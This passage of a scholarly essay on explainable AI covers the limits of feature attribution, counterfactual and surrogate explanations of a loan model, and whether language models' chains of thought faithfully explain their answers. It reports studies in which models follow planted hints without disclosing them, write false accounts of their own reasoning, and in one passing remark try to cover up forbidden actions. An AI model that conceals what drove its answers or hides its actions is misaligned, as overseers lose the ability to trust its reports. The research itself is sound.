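Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference from the comparison, and linear, meaning that features which don't interact get the contributions they would get on their own. SHAP is both. Suppose a user wants to tell from an attribution whether the model behaves in one way or another near an input, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. Her specificity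 is the rate at which she recognises the first behaviour, and her sensitivity the rate at which she recognises the second, each in the worst case over all models considered. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so she can't be sure of doing better than guessing. This is because an attribution also depends on how the model behaves at the comparison cases, which may be far from the input. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, one can construct a model that has both. The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to allow this, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, where attributions do show how a change to the input would affect the output.

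A worst-case result might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. They trained ten networks on each and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a related method, performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the area around the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

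Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. This can take many runs. In one of their calculations, detecting with over 90% sensitivity whether a model reacts to ten pixels takes roughly 20,000. But someone who wants to know what to change has reason to prefer counterfactual explanations to attributions, since running the model can confirm a counterfactual directly. Attributions are still valid explanations of how an output differs from a comparison.

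Different attribution methods also contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy treated as a reason to refuse a loan by one method and as a reason not to refuse it by another. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. But on images divided into large regions, LIME and a version of SHAP gave very similar rankings.

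In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people had encountered such disagreements in their work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. Only two mentioned measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Later studies have found more disagreement and explained some of it. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, the overall top-ten feature lists from SHAP and LIME had eight features in common but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature came eleventh for SHAP. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a classifier fixed and grouped people's ages into bands. In 45–94% of cases, depending on the set-up, SHAP's attributions changed considerably although the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the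 features hardly changed, which suggests that the order is more trustworthy than the numbers, at least within one method. Sarpong and Commey argue that methods often disagree because they make different assumptions and so answer different questions. This is a good reason not to treat every disagreement as an error, but it doesn't help users who don't know which question their tool answers.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that when features are closely correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stay stable when the model is retrained, and rank every feature. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings. This is a serious problem for claims about what drives lending in general, but less serious for explaining a single output, because a retrained model is a different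 model and may really depend on different features.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a faithful explanation may be uninformative. Some methods report the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. For almost every applicant, a tiny change in an input alters the score but not the bank's decision, so the decision's gradient is zero. That is accurate, but a refused applicant can't learn from it how to get a loan.

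### A second cause behind the first

In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, applies the example to lending. A system refuses an applicant because his employment contract is too short, but it would have refused him anyway because of his ethnicity. "Your contract is too short" is true, but it hides the discrimination and wrongly suggests that a longer contract would help.

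A tested counterfactual would avoid that mistake, since running the model with a longer contract would produce another refusal. But a true counterfactual can still hide a second cause. Suppose the bank adds a rule to the loan network that refuses members of an ethnic minority who owe more than €15,000, and the applicant (3, 2) belongs to that minority. "With a debt of €15,000 you would have got the loan" is true and does not mention ethnicity. Changing only her ethnicity in the model would not reveal the rule either, because her score would still be −1. In their experiment with law students, Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals that changed black students' race, which exposed a bias. They warn that a counterfactual that does not change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

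McDonnell proposes that explanations should be contrastive, name the interventions that would bring about the other outcome, and cite stable dependences. The applicant in his example should ask why the system refused him *rather than accepted him*. His short contract can't be the whole answer, because he would still have been refused with a longer one. To get the loan, he would have to change both his contract and his ethnicity, which is absurd. At the bank with the extra rule, the applicant could ask why she must pay off €5,000 when someone else with the same income and debt only has to pay off €2,000. A true answer has to include the rule about the minority.

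A dependence is stable if it holds across a wide range of circumstances. In the original loan network, a debt of €18,000 is barely low enough, and she would be refused again if her income dropped even slightly. With a debt of €15,000 she would get the loan as long as she earned at least €22,500, and with €10,000 she would get it at any income. Telling her this would be more useful than telling her only the smallest repayment that would get her the loan.

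Asking for interventions can conflict with checking for discrimination if people take it as asking for practical advice. A bank that lists only changes an applicant can make will never list her ethnicity. Someone checking for discrimination needs counterfactuals that nobody could act on, including ones that change several features at once.

### Same dependences, different steps

Suppose the bank's program stops as soon as one rule leads to a refusal. If it checks the applicant's score first, it refuses her because of her score and never reaches the rule about the minority. If it checks the rule about the minority first, it refuses her under that rule and never calculates her score. Both versions make the same decision about every possible applicant, so neither counterfactuals about her data nor Shapley values calculated from the decisions can distinguish them. Someone who knows only how the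 decision depends on the inputs therefore can't tell which rule the bank applied to her, which could matter a great deal in court.

A trace would settle this, but it shows only the rules that ran. If the program checks the score first and refuses her on that basis, the minority rule never runs and doesn't appear in the trace. To discover it, an investigator would have to read the code or try other inputs, for example by lowering her debt to €17,000 and then also changing her ethnicity.

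The same limitation applies to the two banks whose networks use different formulas to compute identical scores. Apart from rounding, every counterfactual and every Shapley value is the same for both banks.

Woodward's theory allows explanations to cite a model's internal values as well as its inputs and outputs. Setting h2 to zero is an intervention too, and "without the penalty from h2 the bank would have granted the loan" describes what the refusal depended on. On this view, describing the mechanism adds these internal dependences to the explanation. An applicant who only wants to know how to get the loan does not need them, but one who wants to know whether the bank refused her because of her ethnicity may need them.

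## Can a simplified and partly false account still explain?

A bank could offer a refused applicant a rule that is simpler than its neural network and almost always gives the same result. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such a rule must be wrong in some cases, and that people should stop calling it an explanation. Several philosophers reply that scientists understand gases and animals through models that are also partly false. Whether a falsehood does harm depends largely on the question. What counts as a good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes, so we risk rewarding explanations for being persuasive.

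### A rule that matches 99% of decisions

A surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate a complex one, either for all inputs or only for those close to a particular input. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how LIME builds a local surrogate. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, in which the copies closest to the original input count most. The user sees which features have the largest weights in this formula.

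Suppose someone applies this method to the refused applicant, (3, 2), and varies her income and debt by up to €5,000 each. All the altered applicants owe more than €10,000 and earn at least as much as they owe. The tally of points, s = 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3, is exact for such people, so the method would find this formula.

A student with no income who owes €9,000 has the input (0, 0.9). The rule gives −4.5 + 3 = −1.5, which means a refusal. But the network gives a score of 0 to anyone with no income who owes €10,000 or less, so the bank grants the loan, a defect that can't be seen from the rule.

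The rule gives a different decision from the network for very few applicants, all of whom owe between €6,000 and €10,000 and earn less than they owe. If applicants were spread evenly over incomes up to €50,000 and debts up to €40,000, the rule would match the network's decision for 99% of them.

### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no explanation can match a black box perfectly, because it would then equal the model and people wouldn't need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are, so Rudin thinks people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

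A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while misstating how the model produces them. Models that predict whether someone will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal history, which correlate with race in all the data sets Rudin has used. A surrogate might imitate such a model fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even if the model never uses race. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it said that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, depends on race. She prefers to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

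Her remedy is to use models that people can read. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The loan network is a good candidate for replacement because two rules reproduce all its decisions, apart from rounding. The bank accepts everyone who owes €10,000 or less, and it accepts anyone else if 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3 is at least 0. Replacement is harder for other tasks. Fleisher notes that many developers see a significant gain in accuracy from neural networks in image recognition and translation, and no readable model can do what a large language model does.

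Rudin's argument is sound for surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but an explanation of one output doesn't have to replace the model. "With a debt of €18,000 her score would have been 0" is true, although nobody could reconstruct the network from it. A statement that leaves things out can still be true, but the omissions can make it useless, as another of Rudin's examples shows. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of which parts of the image counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps may correctly show which parts the network used, but they don't explain either label.

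### False assumptions in science

Fleisher discusses what he calls the rationalisation objection, that surrogates merely rationalise a model's outputs. He accepts that a surrogate calculates differently from the model and sometimes gives different results. But he argues that it can still provide enough understanding to be useful, because successful scientific models have the same two features.

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the law works well under many conditions. Biologists make even less realistic assumptions to explain why vampire bats feed blood to others that failed to find a meal. Their model treats the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Leaving out chance and sex makes it easier to see how returning favours can benefit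 the bats in the long run.

Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations idealisations. Fleisher names three benefits that help to distinguish them from plain mistakes:

- They make a model simple enough to grasp.
- They can flag factors that make no important difference, for instance by setting the attraction between molecules to zero.
- They can remove factors that do make a difference, so that people can concentrate on a pattern that interests them.

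He finds all three in LIME. Its formula is linear, it gives unimportant features little or no weight, and it concentrates on small changes, which are the ones people are most likely to make.

Fleisher relaxes factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true. A surrogate may misdescribe how a model calculates, but it must convey real patterns of cause and effect. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, her low income must have led to the refusal. The rule about black defendants fails this test, because changing a defendant's race in the data would not change the prediction of a model that doesn't use race.

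One weakness in the comparison with science is that physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, whereas someone reading LIME's weights usually doesn't know how far they apply. Fleisher concedes that surrogates may rarely succeed at present, partly because LIME and SHAP often disagree. He claims only that they could succeed in principle.

### Explaining a model like a person

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations in the terms people use to explain one another's actions. To understand why a city council banned tall buildings, it is enough to know that most councillors wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so. Scans of their brains are unnecessary. Zerilli relies on Dennett's view that people may treat a chess computer as an agent that wants to win if this helps them predict its moves, without assuming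 that anything inside it resembles a wish.

According to Zerilli, a brief explanation is often enough to assess a decision if it lets people predict the system's outputs. Those predictions should be at least as accurate as the ones people can make from the reasons human officials give. In one case, LIME revealed that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is enough to show that the classifier had a bad reason. Zerilli thinks people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for example when the brief one predicts badly or when engineers have to repair a malfunction.

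Zerilli requires an explanation to be true of a model's behaviour but not of its inner workings. He admits that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the model used only age and criminal history. He would still consider it valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, since it would reflect a real correlation. That seems too generous, because a defendant who relied on it in court would be claiming that the model used race when race was not an input.

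His comparison with people also assumes that machine learning systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the classifiers he had in mind, but some recent language models have tried to cover up forbidden actions. A brief account of what such a model "wants" may therefore fail just when it matters.

An everyday explanation can be true, however. One could tell the refused applicant, "The network counted your income beyond your debt in your favour and your debt above €10,000 against you, and the debt counted for more." This is brief and uses no formulas, yet it correctly describes what h1 and h2 do. It also works for the student, who has no income beyond debt and no debt above €10,000, and therefore scores 0.

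### Understanding as successful use

Páez, who rejects deductive explanations of a network's outputs, gives up factivity altogether. In his view, surrogates are never strictly true of the models they imitate, but they can be "true enough", in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase. He holds that people understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for instance to predict what it would do in other circumstances, repair it, profit from it or game it. One can test this by watching what they do, without guessing what they think.

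How much someone must be able to do depends on the situation. Scientists may need a detailed map of causes, while other users may manage with a small decision tree that includes a few accidental correlations. Páez prefers such trees to counterfactuals and feature attributions for single outputs because they show users how the features work together. In one experiment he cites, saliency maps helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. He also complains that researchers seldom check whether people understand their methods. Only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a user study.

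His main example of a helpful simple model supports Rudin's view at least as much as his own. It is a short list of if–then rules for estimating stroke risk, which Rudin helped develop. The list makes the predictions itself, about as accurately as some more complex methods, rather than serving as a surrogate for a black box.

Truth is also harder to give up than Páez suggests. Philosophers who share his emphasis on use, such as Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, require people to draw *correct* conclusions about what would have happened if things had been different. Páez objects that many such claims are impossible to check. That is a serious problem for theories about the climate or the economy, but anyone with access to a trained model can usually change the input and run it again. People therefore need true beliefs about what a model would do to use it successfully, even if they are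 wrong about how it works.

### When does an omission mislead?

The local loan rule would help the applicant if she wanted to know how to get a loan, because it gives the right decision for any debt at her current income and for any income at her current debt. It would badly mislead a risk manager who asked whether the network lends to people who can't repay, because it is wrong about the people that manager should worry about.

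The difference comes from the question rather than the person asking it. If the applicant wanted to contest the refusal, one of her best arguments might be that the bank lends to a student with no income but refuses her with an income of €30,000, and she would not learn this from the rule.

An omission is harmless if restoring the missing detail would not change the answer to the question. The listener also needs a way to tell where the account stops being reliable. Nothing in the formula 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3 indicates that it fails for small debts. The bank could fix this by adding that the formula covers only people who owe at least €10,000 and earn at least as much as they owe. The rule is then true, so in this case the explanation can be short and still satisfy factivity.

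This may not work for a large network, where a simple formula might not be exactly right over any useful range. The explainer could then state the size of the errors and the cases used to measure them. An average error is not enough, because the loan rule is wrong in only 1% of cases, but they all involve the same kind of applicant.

### What the listener already believes

*A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) proposes a definition that builds on counterfactual explanations. Under this definition, the quality of an explanation also depends on how far the listener already believes each fact the explainer could offer.

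Suppose the loan network refuses two applicants who each have an income of €30,000 and a debt of €20,000. Their traces are identical, and both refusals depend on the size of the debt and on the network's extra penalty for debt above €10,000. One applicant thinks the bank has her debt on file as €10,000, so she needs to know that the recorded figure is €20,000. The other knows what is in her file but assumes that the network only deducts debt from income, so she needs to know about the penalty.

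*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also starts from the listener, and treats an explanation as something a speaker offers to help with a decision, such as where to intervene. A questioner's expectations affect what the question means. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why someone asked 'why'*, found that people work out which alternative a questioner has in mind by considering what that person finds surprising once the outcome is known.

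Mahon and colleagues argue that the outputs of language models are especially hard to explain well. A definition like theirs requires a set of facts on which the output depends, and such a set is often hard to obtain. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) gives the example of a clinic that scores patients for possible heart trouble. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. A high troponin result therefore raises the score by exactly 1. When a clinician gives a chatbot the same result, its recommendation and stated reasons both change, but she has no stable list of factors to check the change against.

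The listener's beliefs also cause difficulties. An attribution graph may show that an answer depended on hundreds of internal features that few users have any beliefs about. A language model that explains its own answer also has to guess what the user found surprising. Besch and Gerstenberg found no consistent connection between the tested models' judgements of what was expected and the alternatives those models chose.

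### Many useful explanations

If people need different things from an explanation, it may be a mistake to look for a single best one. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, recommends collecting a set of differing explanations and combining them. Part of the argument is a theorem about what happens when the cases change. Suppose an explanation is almost as accurate as the truth overall, with an average extra error of at most ε, but has an average extra error of at least δ in some region. If a share λ of the cases then moves into that region, the extra error becomes at least

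λ·δ − ε

For the loan rule, ε is 0.01, and δ is 1 among the people whose decisions it gets wrong. If students like the one above came to make up a fifth of the bank's applicants, the theorem would guarantee an error rate of at least 19%. The actual rate would be 20.8%, even though neither the rule nor the network had changed.

Li also created 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula with four features and trained five kinds of model on them. All five were accurate, but SHAP gave the features different importance in each, and in two of them it reversed the order of late payments and credit use. In another test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, predicted such scores. Its typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with a slightly inaccurate one and 0.81 with the true formula.

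This is good evidence that a partly false explanation can be useful for prediction, but weaker evidence about single outputs. As with retrained models, each set of SHAP values may be right about its own model. Li calls an explanation "faithful" if it is close to the true relationships in the data, rather than to one model's computation, and "useful" if it helps a model predict, rather than if it helps a person. Combining explanations from several credit models might show what generally affects credit scores, but a refused applicant wants to know about the model that refused her.

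### Explanation or persuasion?

If explanations count as better when they fit the listener's beliefs, explainers have a reason to say whatever people will accept. An applicant who thinks banks care mainly about salaries will readily believe that she needs an income of €35,000. The figure is correct at her current debt, but this explanation may keep her from learning that her debt counts twice.

In *Beyond Evidence*, Hsu, Chang and colleagues study explanations that correct misinformation. They tailor each explanation to a description of the reader's situation, thoughts and emotions, and evaluate it on six qualities as readers perceive them, including agreement. Seeking agreement makes sense when the correction is true, but a bank that judged its explanations the same way might end up choosing those that led to the fewest complaints.

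Mahon and colleagues have a partial defence because their account builds on counterfactual dependence. If the output must depend on every fact offered, the listener's beliefs can affect only which true facts the explainer selects. But a selection of true facts can still mislead. The bank with the hidden rule against a minority does this when it mentions only the applicant's debt.

There is also evidence that explanations can become more convincing and less faithful at the same time. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Prompts that used rationales as a guide led to smaller edits that better matched the evidence people considered important. But these edits were less faithful, meaning they changed the models' decisions less often.

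It is harder for an explanation to pass by persuasion alone when the test is whether people can use it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) examines whether explanations help people predict how a model will respond when the input changes. Someone who believed a false explanation would tend to make wrong predictions if the test included cases where the falsehood matters. For example, a person who had learned only the local loan rule would predict correctly for 99 of 100 typical applicants, and the test would reveal the problem only if it included people with small debts and hardly any income.

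## Do the steps a language model writes out explain its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and almost any of them will explain an answer afterwards if asked. Both texts look like step-by-step accounts and are much easier to get than an attribution graph. But written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, and an explanation written afterwards can't have helped produce the answer. The written steps matter most when a task is too long for the model to complete without them.

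### Text before the answer and text after it

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so reasoning text that comes before an answer, called a chain of thought, can be one of the answer's causes. Suppose a bank gives the loan formulas to a language model and asks it about the refused applicant. The model writes that her surplus income adds 2 points, that her excess debt subtracts 3 points, that the total is −1, and that the bank should refuse. To test whether the answer depends on this text, someone could change "subtracts 3 points" to "subtracts 1 point", delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model then gets a total of 1 and recommends the loan, its answer depended on that step. If it still recommends a refusal, either it corrected the mistake or something else determined its answer.

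This test doesn't work for an explanation written after the answer, because editing the explanation can't change the answer. Such an explanation may still be true, even though it played no part in producing the answer.

### What chains of thought leave out

The best-known experiments add something to a prompt that could change the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading features, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned only 25% of the hints that had influenced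 its answers, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of several hints pointing to a wrong answer. For example, one hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

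How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about unauthorised access but only 35.5% of those about their own earlier answer. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Chains of thought may be least informative about influences that seem harmless.

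DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests. The two studies therefore don't show whether models have become more faithful.

The scoring method alone can change the result considerably. A procedure that began by searching for telltale words gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the Stanford professor, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because a chain of thought can mention the professor and still present the choice as independent. In a companion study of the same cases, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective property that one number can capture.

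A low rate of acknowledging hints may not be a fault. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models mentioned hints in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials, although they nearly always said they had noticed them when asked afterwards. But this figure covers all hints that could have influenced the answer, including any that did not. If a hint made no difference, a chain of thought that omits it is not missing any part of the explanation.

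Users often see less of a model's reasoning than researchers do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither contained such words. Several leading companies now show only a summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders can't properly measure how faithful the chain of thought is in their newest models.

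Models also give unfaithful reasoning when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of the two chains of thought must then support a false answer.

Whether a model discloses an influence on its answer also depends on where the influence comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models with cues about what a user would prefer. All 15 followed the preference without mentioning it more often when the cue came from a software tool than when it came from the user's message. Some tasks can't be done without a chain of thought, but the paper notes that fitting an answer to a preference may take no multi-step reasoning, so the chain of thought may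 serve only as an "optional report".

### When the answer needs the written steps

A model's layers run once per token, so it can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something down. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares language models to a man who can only add single digits. He can multiply numbers of any length if he has paper for his running totals, but following the same rules without paper, he soon fails.

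*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a theorem about such cases. On tasks that consist entirely of steps building on one another, replacing a model's finished chain of thought with text that depends only on the question reduces its accuracy to what is possible without a chain of thought, however the model was trained. If a model does better than that with its own chain of thought, its success must come from what it wrote.

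The loan calculation is far too short for this theorem to apply, so a model could work out the score internally without using the steps it writes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought, tracks their effects, and finds that task difficulty affects how much the written steps matter.

Even a useful chain of thought can contain steps that don't affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how probable the final answer was after each step. The models typically moved between provisional guesses and then settled on an answer, often in a single step and well before the end. The remaining steps did not change the answer's probability, and cutting them shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. A reader who wants to know what produced an answer should therefore concentrate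 on the steps before the model settled on it.

However, testing the steps one at a time can make it seem that none of them affects the answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing or deleting a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. The same problem arises when testing a model's internal parts, if another part can take over for the one being tested.

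*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model's real reasoning takes place in its internal states. It sets a high standard for evidence to the contrary, which would have to show that changing a relevant written step systematically changes the answer, that extra text without that content doesn't bring the same benefit, and that the model settles on its answer while writing out the reasoning, not beforehand. The theorem supports the condition about extra text, but only for highly serial tasks. The internal view remains plausible for easier tasks.

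Researchers can also test a step by altering the model's weights. If a chain of thought includes "Dallas is in Texas", they could edit that sentence to test what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls contextual faithfulness, or remove that fact from the model's weights to test parametric faithfulness. The paper finds that the two properties are related but asymmetric. They can differ because the answer may depend on a fact stored in the weights even if deleting the sentence that states it changes nothing.

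Some systems force the answer to depend on the written steps. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, a model translates the question into a program, and a computer runs it. For the loan, the model would write the formulas as code, and the code would produce the refusal. Readers can see exactly how the program produced the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. The method also works only for questions that someone could turn into code.

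### "Why did you say that?"

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that explanations requested after an answer are not explanations in the usual sense. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts text that suits the request. An account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or internal activity behind the answer. If the model can't access these while writing, its text can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe. He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

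The argument depends on the claim that the model has no access to how its answer arose, which is too strong. If the question comes in the same conversation, the attention layers can use numbers that the model computed while producing the answer, as well as the words. Only experiments can show whether models use these numbers. Sarkar also contrasts these texts with LIME and SHAP, which he counts as true explanations of the mechanism, but both tools usually just run the model on altered inputs and summarise the results.

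Choi objects to the demand for a mechanism, arguing that someone who asks "Why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. A report of internal activity would not help, as in Zerilli's example of the city council. Sarkar partly agrees. He grants that everyday explanations rarely describe mechanisms, and says a person who uses AI to write a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does.

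Choi's view fits a user who asks why the formula is correct, but not one who suspects that something improper influenced the answer. Suppose a model picks an answer because a professor recommended it and then supports it with a flawless argument from physics. The user has good reasons to believe the answer, but would be wrong to conclude that the model would have given it without the recommendation.

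### Can a model tell what would have changed its answer?

Claims about what would have changed an answer are easier to check than claims about internal steps. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models predict, for example, whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. They collected predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew where each model's prediction changed. They then asked the models to alter each case so that their prediction would change, and tested the altered case in a new conversation.

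On the income task, 97% of the alterations changed the prediction, but most were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 2.9% of the time. When the researchers explicitly asked for the smallest change, this rose to 14.9%, but only 36% of the alterations on the income task changed the prediction.

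Both failures would mislead the refused loan applicant. "With no debt you would have got the loan" is true but greatly overstates how much she has to reduce her debt. "With a debt of €19,000 you would have got the loan" is false, because her score would still be −0.5.

These models are old, and larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested whether ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families could edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change their own classifications. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This does not show that larger models have overcome the problem found by Mayne and colleagues, who saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. Replacing "terrible" with "great" can reverse a review's classification even if the model cannot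 identify the point at which its classification changes. The Llama and Qwen study also measured how much of the text stayed the same, not whether a smaller edit would have been enough.

### Helping prediction and reporting the cause

Researchers also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Hong and Roth showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. Participants predicted the answers first without GPT-4's explanations, then with them.

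Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could easily be due to chance with 700 questions. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

Language models acting as predictors gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Chains of thought helped them no more than explanations written after the answer did. If a text helped because it had played a part in producing the answer, we would expect chains of thought to help more.

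*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model tested. It concludes that models have knowledge about themselves that an outside observer lacks. This is some evidence against Sarkar's view, but knowing how a model tends to answer is different from knowing how a particular answer arose.

The two banks with identical scores show why helping people predict decisions differs from reporting what caused them. Anyone who understood the first bank's hidden units could predict the rival's decisions almost perfectly, but would be wrong about how the rival reached them. Conversely, "unit h2 had the value 1" correctly names the cause of the first bank's refusal, but nobody could predict the next decision from that statement alone. *Would this change your answer?* reports a practical case of this kind, in which output from interpretability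 tools did not improve predictions about the model Qwen3-8B beyond what its transcripts already allowed.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, compared a model's predictions with the rules it gave for them. In each of 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 received 60 labelled points on a plane, labelled a grid of further points and described the rule it had used. In six tasks, both the model's labels and its rule matched the true pattern. In four, the labels largely matched the pattern but the rule did not, so the rule can't account for the labels. In the other ten, neither matched.

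The researchers compared both with the true pattern, so these ten failures don't prove that the explanations were unfaithful. The model may have followed a wrong rule and described it accurately. The six successes don't prove faithfulness either. Over all 20 tasks, the model's labels agreed 91% of the time with a simple method that gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour. A model that worked this way could label the inside of a circle correctly without using any rule about circles.

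### Does "sometimes unfaithful" mean "not an explanation"?

Written reasoning can still explain an answer, despite these experiments. The 69.7% rate describes thousands of answers together, so it doesn't establish whether a particular chain of thought is accurate. If a model writes that it is following the professor's recommendation, and it would in fact have answered differently without the recommendation, its chain of thought includes a real cause of the answer. But given the rate, nobody should accept a particular chain of thought without further evidence.

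A false step in an explanation is a more serious fault than a missing one. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still mention other considerations on which the answer depended, and so explain part of it. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) found that models' explanations generally did not contain enough information to account for their outputs. "She owes €20,000" would be insufficient in this sense, because it is equally true of the neighbour who got the loan. Haiku's false statement that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 gave a good reason to believe the answer was 95, but if explanations must be true, it did not explain how Haiku got that answer.

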